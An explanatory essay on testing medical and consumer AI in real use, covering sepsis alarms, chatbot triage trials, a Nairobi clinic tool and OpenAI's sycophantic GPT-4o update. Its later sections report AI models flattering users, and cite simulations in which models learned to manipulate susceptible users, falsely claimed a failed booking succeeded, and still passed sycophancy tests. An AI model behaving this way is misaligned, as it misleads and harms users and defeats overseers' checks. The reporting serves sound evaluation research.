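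A single hospital system is also a narrow basis for judging a product that hundreds of hospitals use. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But the model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model flagged 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

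### How the staff's orders become evidence

A warning time of zero suggests that the staff may have noticed first. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

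| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before staff began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated four kinds of order as signs that staff had begun to act: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis hospitalisations, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. An ordinary evaluation counts an alert as a successful early prediction if it comes after the first order but before the patient meets the criteria, although the staff learn nothing new from it.

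Suppose a nurse finds a patient feverish and confused. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, which are entered in the electronic record. At the next calculation, the formula counts the antibiotics as evidence of sepsis, so the score rises past the threshold and the software alerts the doctor who has just placed the orders. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because the inputs now contain some information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. The orders change the model's inputs but not its weights, unlike user ratings that a chatbot developer feeds back into training.

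The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers discarded scores recorded after the first blood culture order. It fell only slightly, to 0.61, when they discarded scores recorded after the first order for fluids. This pattern fits the leakage explanation, since doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, so leakage doesn't account for the whole fall. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when staff began to act, and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall may therefore come from having less data. A repair that removed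 orders from the inputs of Epic's model would stop the leakage, but the model would still lack information that nobody had collected yet.

Differences in the length of patients' records could have pushed the figure to 0.47, slightly below that of a coin toss, so it does not mean that the scores were actively misleading. Sepsis patients typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days. A patient with a longer record has more chances to reach one high score.

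All three rows of the table describe the same model at the same hospital. A tester reporting on the model alone could have published 0.87 or 0.47, depending on how the test handled the staff's orders. Kamran and colleagues found the problem from the order of events in existing hospital records, without observing anyone at work. Replaying stored data can therefore detect a harmful interaction if the test's designer knows to look for one.

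### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust the model using data on their own past patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' assessments, procedures and medication.

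*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the team discarded scores from after the staff's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so it largely passed the test that the first version had failed. In the cases it flagged correctly, it was ahead of the staff by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

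The study used Sepsis-3, a common research definition under which a patient has a suspected infection only if staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. The staff's actions are therefore part of the outcome as well as the input. The hospitals were also using the new version's alerts during the study, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, making the flagged patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis.

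Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that loop by running the new version silently. For more than five months, the software calculated scores for patients at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and between 0.85 and 0.94 under the three definitions the team tried. Because the scores were hidden, these good results suggest that live alerts prompting doctors are not the main reason for the improvement.

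Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. Under Sepsis-3, discarding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Discarding those from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75 but improved a second measure, which gives more weight to how many flagged patients have sepsis. The second version's accuracy may still depend partly on the staff's suspicions, but far less than the first version's did.

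The value of a few hours' warning depends on when treatment should begin. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians using written accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than they would on a busy ward. Even so, the result suggests that an alarm three hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time can still come after the point when clinicians would recommend antibiotics.

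The second version still produces many false alarms. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, at the threshold where it flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 82 per cent of sepsis cases but also 19 per cent of the patients without sepsis. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

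### From an alert to a treatment

Far fewer researchers have studied what staff do with these alerts. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the figure to alarm fatigue and workload as much as to the model's faults. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time before sepsis patients received antibiotics.

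The most encouraging evidence comes from a different alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with sustained advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a prospective cohort study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Adams and colleagues followed patients at several hospitals through routine care, without assigning them to treatments. They compared sepsis patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. Mortality was 18.7 per cent lower in the promptly confirmed group, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The median time to a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter, according to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

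TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the difference in deaths must come from the staff's response, or from something that accompanies a prompt response. The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were and how their illness first appeared, but an overstretched team may be slow both to confirm alerts and to provide other care. Its patients would die more often even if confirming an alert had no effect. The comparison also does not show how the same patients would have fared without TREWS, because all of them had an alert.

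Random assignment deals with both problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found only three that measured what happened after hospitals started using an alarm. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent without it. Unless that difference arose by chance, the alert and the staff's response to it together caused it. However, faster antibiotics do not guarantee that more patients survive.

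### Why accuracy and response cannot be measured apart

A more sensitive model can produce a worse alarm. In an example with invented numbers, a ward has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and the hospital can run its alarm in setting A or setting B. Setting B flags more of the sepsis cases than setting A but also gives many more false alarms, and the staff have grown tired of it.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
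|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Other patients flagged | 47.5 of 950 (5%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 42% | 14% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 90% | 50% |
| Sepsis patients treated because of an alert | 31.5 | 22.5 |

These figures are averages over many such wards. Setting A leads staff to treat about 31 sepsis patients and setting B about 22, even though the alarm misses 15 cases in setting A and only five in setting B. Staff in setting B also act on about 142 false alarms, compared with 43 in setting A, which means more needless tests and perhaps needless antibiotics.

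The last row of the table is 50 patients times the share flagged times the share of alerts that staff act on. It is a mistake to take the two shares from separate tests. Suppose the hospital measures its staff under setting A and finds that they act on 90 per cent of alerts. The developer's documents state that setting B flags 90 per cent of sepsis cases. Multiplying these figures gives about 40 treated patients, but the true number is 22. Both measurements are correct, but staff acted on 90 per cent of alerts when they received 82, and setting B sends them 330.

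Setting B would lead to more treated sepsis patients than setting A if staff acted on more than 70 per cent of B's alerts. Whether they would depends on how steeply their response falls as false alarms increase. None of the studies above measured that relationship, and the figure of 13 per cent comes from one health system with many other pressures on its staff. Setting B resembles the real alarms in that about 14 per cent of its alerts are correct, close to the 12 per cent that Wong and colleagues found in 2021. Setting A's 42 per cent is higher than the figure for either Epic version at the thresholds described here.

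The example also assumes that staff are equally likely to act on any alert, but they may respond mainly to alerts about patients they were already worried about. The 22 patients in setting B would then have received treatment anyway, and the alarm would have added nothing, even though every percentage in the table would stay the same. Kamran's findings make this a serious possibility for the first Epic model. Staff who trust an alarm may also order fewer tests of their own, which would give the model less data and make its measured accuracy out of date.

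A hospital can avoid these errors by measuring how the alarm and staff perform together. It could randomly assign different thresholds to different wards, keep some wards without alerts, and count how many sepsis patients on each ward receive antibiotics in time. This takes longer than replaying old records or running the alarm silently, and it exposes patients to an alarm that may not work. Those two tests should therefore come first, because even attentive staff cannot make an alarm useful if it ranks patients no better than chance.

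## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

Unlike a hospital's sepsis alarm, a medical chatbot usually has no patient record to read and no trained staff to advise. The person with the symptoms decides what to type and what to do about the reply, so mistakes can occur both before and after the model runs. Surveys suggest that about one adult in six uses chatbots to look for health information at least once a month, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article reprinted by CNA Lifestyle.

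### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial to test how well people do when they use chatbots for medical advice. They posted a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the trial the largest study of the public using language models for medical decisions.

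Doctors helped to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, each describing an imaginary patient's symptoms, history and lifestyle. The 1,298 participants lived in Britain, and most had no medical training. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some consulted one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The control group used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search.

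The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. According to a Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while participants who used them identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2 per cent for participants using them. The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure.

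The models rarely failed to name conditions when they had the whole scenario, so the shortfall arose almost entirely in the interaction between the person and the model. In judging urgency, however, the models alone were wrong about 44 per cent of the time, and involving a user raised that error rate by only about 12 percentage points. A test of the models alone would therefore have revealed their poor judgement of urgency, but not the much larger drop in diagnostic accuracy when a user was involved.

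### Where the information went

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. About half the mistakes appeared to come from the users, who left out important symptoms or typed too little. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

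Participants' wording also affected the advice they got. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to go to hospital, while the other described a "terrible" headache and got the advice to lie down in a dark room. Medical students learn "worst headache ever" as a warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the difference in wording had some medical meaning. But a doctor who heard "terrible" would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it began.

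The models also made mistakes, such as giving an emergency phone number with too few digits. Their replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. When a reply lists the right condition among several wrong ones, the reader has to do part of the diagnosis.

When a task has several steps, their success rates multiply. In an invented example, users supply enough detail in 60 per cent of cases, the model names the right condition in 95 per cent of those, and users pick it out of the reply in 60 per cent of those. Users then end up with the right answer in about 34 per cent of all cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). A perfect model would raise that only to 36 per cent.

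Bean told the New York Times that the burden should not fall wholly on users, because a chatbot could ask follow-up questions as a doctor does. On that view, the system includes the user, and the product should be designed to draw out the user's symptoms.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

People who write medical exam questions choose the relevant facts and state them clearly. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that deciding which facts matter takes a good deal of experience. An exam tests only what a model does after someone else has made that decision, and no patient has to act on the model's answer.

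A second language model can play the patient and hold a conversation with the first. Bean and colleagues found that these simulated patients did not predict the failures of real participants either, even though they seem closer to real use. One likely reason is that a model playing a patient reports its symptoms fully and fluently, and has enough medical knowledge to recognise a sensible suggestion. A designer could make the simulated patient vaguer, but would first have to study real patients to learn what they leave out.

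### Newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had since phased out the model used in the trial. According to the company's internal data, its current models make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Ethan Goh of Stanford University said that people may describe an invented illness differently from their own. That could bias the results in either direction, since a real patient knows where it hurts but may be frightened or embarrassed.

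Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for health questions, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. They made it choose a letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to an emergency department now, and did not let it ask clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 written cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format but not the medical facts.

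| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Urgency underrated, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The 50 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because every answer counted in it advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no same-day option, so the judges scored these answers as C, which means within 24 to 48 hours. The original figure of 51.6 per cent also comes from 16 variants of only four cases. When given the basic version of each case, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of one of the four.

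A multiple-choice format could also lower a score. In a separate experiment on an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts but gave the right advice in all 25 when answering in free text. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A tester who used only one format could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemini.

These results suggest that newer models judge urgency fairly well from a complete description. They can't be compared directly with the 56.3 per cent in the Oxford trial, because the cases differ and 24 of the 60 allowed two acceptable answers. More importantly, no patients took part. In 60 per cent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice may be sound, but it protects patients only if they check correctly and act on the result.

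Follow-up questions are a more direct remedy for what went wrong in the Oxford study. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, an assistant designed to ask for details that users may not volunteer. Only a trial with users can show whether more questions lead to better decisions. Bean's team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries and languages, which would show how much newer models help.

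### The same model in Nairobi clinics

GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford trial, was also used in AI Consult, a tool that helped clinicians in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to the model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision.

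The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, using a method equivalent to random assignment. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a month-long introduction period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14.

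Penda had struggled to get clinicians to use the tool. With an earlier version, they had to click a button to request advice and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in the first month clinicians left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software recorded warnings without showing them. Penda watched clinicians at work and found that replies arrived too slowly to be useful, a fault that had not appeared in testing. Its engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. They also adjusted the warnings to avoid the alarm fatigue that hospital sepsis alarms cause.

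From March, colleagues coached one another and managers showed each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group. Most of the reductions in errors also became larger.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
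|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and encouragement for much of this growth. These probably did help, but Penda did not assign coaching at random, and it was improving the software and giving clinicians practice over the same weeks. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap. The study does show that access to the model alone was not enough, since the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month were too small to distinguish from chance.

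The benefit to patients is less certain. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40 per cent of patients answered. The raters saw only written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may reflect better note-keeping. Visits in the AI group also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters, who agreed with one another only moderately.

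Two deaths show that the software's warnings could help only if someone saw them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the control group. The software had recorded several red warnings, but by design nobody saw them. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died during the first month, when red warnings did not appear reliably. The software had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw this. A test of the model's output alone would have counted both sets of warnings as successes.

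The Nairobi results make it hard to attribute the Oxford results to GPT-4o alone. Clinical officers know which symptoms to record and can recognise poor advice, and they had coaching that the public does not get from a chatbot. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on many other tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

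On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

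Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks that required choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, this could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate the chatbots in the Oxford trial.

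In the Oxford trial, as in the hotel review experiment, the AI was much stronger alone and people failed to benefit fully from it. The Oxford result was worse than the average, though, because chatbot users did no better than people without a chatbot. A likely explanation is that the Oxford chatbots had only what the participants typed, whereas in the review and bird experiments the person and the AI judged the same item.

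The person cannot be left out here, because the models scored 94.9 per cent on descriptions that doctors had helped to write, and a patient at home has no such description to paste in. The Penda study shows that the tool helped clinicians, but it did not measure GPT-4o alone, so it does not show whether clinicians using the tool outperformed the model. Either way, somebody in a clinic still has to examine the patient.

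### Which user, and which product

Trials with real users are slow and costly, so testers more often rate a model's answers. Those ratings depend on what the rater knows about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put health and finance questions without personal details to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a specific profile. Professionals in health and finance wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as illness, debt and isolation.

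When o3 took the profiles of highly vulnerable users into account, its average rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers then added up to five personal facts to the questions so that the models could adapt their answers. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, about a point below the ratings that ignored the profile. The profiles did not simply make o3 stricter, because its ratings of financial advice for the least vulnerable users went up. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

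Testers also tend to reach a model through its application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software send it text. The public uses an app or a website, where the company may add instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for GPT-5.3 Instant by putting 401 questions from two safety benchmarks to the ChatGPT website and to the API, three times each, with and without web search.

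On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the website was less accurate than the API without search (85.9 against 88.5 per cent) but more accurate with search (84.4 against 80.6 per cent). On the other benchmark, which concerns social bias, the website scored slightly lower with and without search, but the differences could be due to chance. With search on, the website and the API usually relied on different sources, and only about 4 per cent of the web pages cited for a question appeared in answers from both.

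The differences in accuracy are small and come from questions that were not requests for medical advice, but they are a reason for caution about results such as those of Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Encarnación and colleagues also cite research in which the two routes differed in sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

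## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings in the training loop

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

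OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI's staff applied their quickest remedy, which was to change the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, without altering the model's weights. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

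### How a reward signal can lose its influence

To produce an update, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores come from several sources, called reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The importance OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

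The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it does not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI says that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

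Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a doubtful business. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one. The new ratings signal favours the flattering answer by 0.15, so if engineers add only that signal, the frank answer still scores higher overall. It would also score higher if they made only a different change that favours flattery by 0.10. Together the two changes favour flattery by 0.25, which outweighs the unchanged primary signal, so training makes the flattering answer more likely.

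OpenAI wrote in its first post that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the new step was apparently using them as a separate reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI defends the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That defence is weaker for a thumbs-up, which may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer.

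### The loop through the users

Training on ratings creates a loop:

1. Users read ChatGPT's answers and rate some of them.
2. OpenAI turns the ratings into a reward signal.
3. Training with that signal changes the model's weights.
4. The changed model gives users different answers, which they rate in turn.

In the standard's terms, the training pipeline is an enabling system for ChatGPT. Users would be outside the pipeline if OpenAI trained only on written examples and the judgements of paid staff, but they become an element of it when their ratings are used in training. Their ratings change the model that the pipeline produces, and that model affects them in turn. Users are an unusual element because nobody instructs them. A paid annotator follows written guidelines, while a user may press the thumbs-up button for any reason. Unlike the hospital staff's orders, the ratings alter the model's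 weights, so they also change the answers given to people who never rate anything.

Meta has measured the effect of such training on a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reactions that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives a "Love" reaction, often in conversations about personal or emotional matters. The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether an answer would get one, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

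| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell too. People often give a heart to a farewell, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye mid-conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Such questions might have helped the participants in the Oxford medical trial. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 10 in 10,000 messages to about 13.

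Meta's experiment and OpenAI's update each cover roughly one round of the loop, so neither shows whether flattery grows with repetition. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated rounds. In each round, a model talked to simulated users, and their ratings trained the next version. Within a few rounds, models encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and falsely told others that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward such answers. The experiment therefore shows what the loop can produce when some people reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do.

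### The decision to release

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model. For the April update, the checks gave mixed results.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users; also questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
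| Trials on live users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Flattery and unwarranted agreement | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because a few testers had subjective doubts and releasing it because the figures were good. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The company had been giving more weight to usage figures since early 2023, when Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, and his colleagues began to track how often people used the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

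The trials on live users were poor evidence about flattery, because they measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn that approval. The trials were likely to go well whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering. The expert testers could tell the difference, but OpenAI had no firm rule for when their judgement should outweigh the figures.

The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI said the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If so, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the release, but the information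 did not reach the decision-makers in a form to which they gave much weight.

Han and colleagues at Meta recommend a release check that resembles the one that misled OpenAI. Across ten versions of their chatbot, the average predicted score for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, so they propose using the score to block versions that users will like less. They say companies should also check helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since the score mainly captures a positive tone. OpenAI had other checks, but none measured the trait that its new reward was likely to encourage.

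### What a test for flattery would have found

A tester could have found the fault in the model itself, without any users, by giving the model a list of bad business plans and false claims and counting how often it praised or accepted them. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that several AI assistants often wrongly admitted mistakes when a user questioned them, and repeated errors the user had made. It also found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, which was a reason for caution about training on user approval.

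Model-level analysis would therefore probably have been enough to detect this fault. The wider analysis explains why OpenAI did not do a model-level one. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered malicious users, whereas flattery harms people using the product as intended.

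OpenAI would also have had to let a bad result stop the release. It already tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. A test that measured only the change from March to April would have understated the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times counts the March version among them.

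In simulations by Williams and colleagues, when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained model identified them from clues in their background and manipulated them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than they had before training. A test can still detect this behaviour, but only if its designers include susceptible users. The April update was easier to catch because it flattered almost everybody.

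### What changed at OpenAI

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when trials on live users looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain versions early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would lengthen the feedback loop, since a user who enjoys praise for a business plan today might resent it when the business fails. However, long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click.

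The rollback only partly fixed the problem. It restored the March version, which OpenAI called more balanced but which Altman's remark appears to cover. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it probably cannot explain most of these cases.

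In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told employees the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Better tests do not remove that commercial pressure, which affects what the company trains for and what it releases.

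### Flattery in later models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models included GPT-4o and, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, GPT-5. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but on average the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature. These rates may not hold for models released since.

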